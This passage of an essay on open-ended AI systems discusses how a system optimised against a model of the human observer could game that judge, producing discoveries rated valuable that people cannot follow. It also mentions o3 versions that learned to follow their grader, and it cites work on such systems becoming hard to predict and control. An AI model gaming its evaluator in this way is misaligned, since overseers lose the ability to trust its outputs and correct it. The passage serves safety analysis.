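Hughes and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that open-ended discovery could help people manage the risks of superhuman AI, much as societies develop new norms and institutions to govern increasingly capable people. They make this conditional on guiding the system towards knowledge that people can understand and benefit from, and they think foundation models can help guide it by standing in for human interest.

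The main difficulty with this position is that the system is optimised against a model of the human observer. Under enough optimisation pressure, it could learn to produce discoveries that the model rates as understandable and valuable but that people can't follow. Retraining the judge on human feedback would help, but it conflicts with Hughes and colleagues' own definition, which requires the observer's loss function to be fixed in advance, without knowledge of the system. Otherwise, an observer could make any system count as open-ended by ignoring its output and inventing something better. A judge that changes in response to the system's output doesn't meet this requirement, so its rising scores wouldn't prove continued discovery. Designers could get around the problem by retraining one judge to guide the system and measuring the results with another that the system never trains against.

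Sheth and colleagues, in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (2025), argue that researchers have paid too little attention to the risks of open-ended systems. Because such a system keeps changing and builds on its own output, it may become harder to predict and control, and an alignment check done today may no longer apply after the system changes. They call for safety measures to be developed alongside the systems.

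If varied training does favour reward-seeking, open-ended training may add to these dangers, because an open-ended system creates its own variety and no one decides in advance how much is enough. A sceptic could answer that the dangers belong to capable AI in general, since the versions of o3 that learned to follow their grader came from ordinary reinforcement learning and the best-known open-ended agents have only played games.
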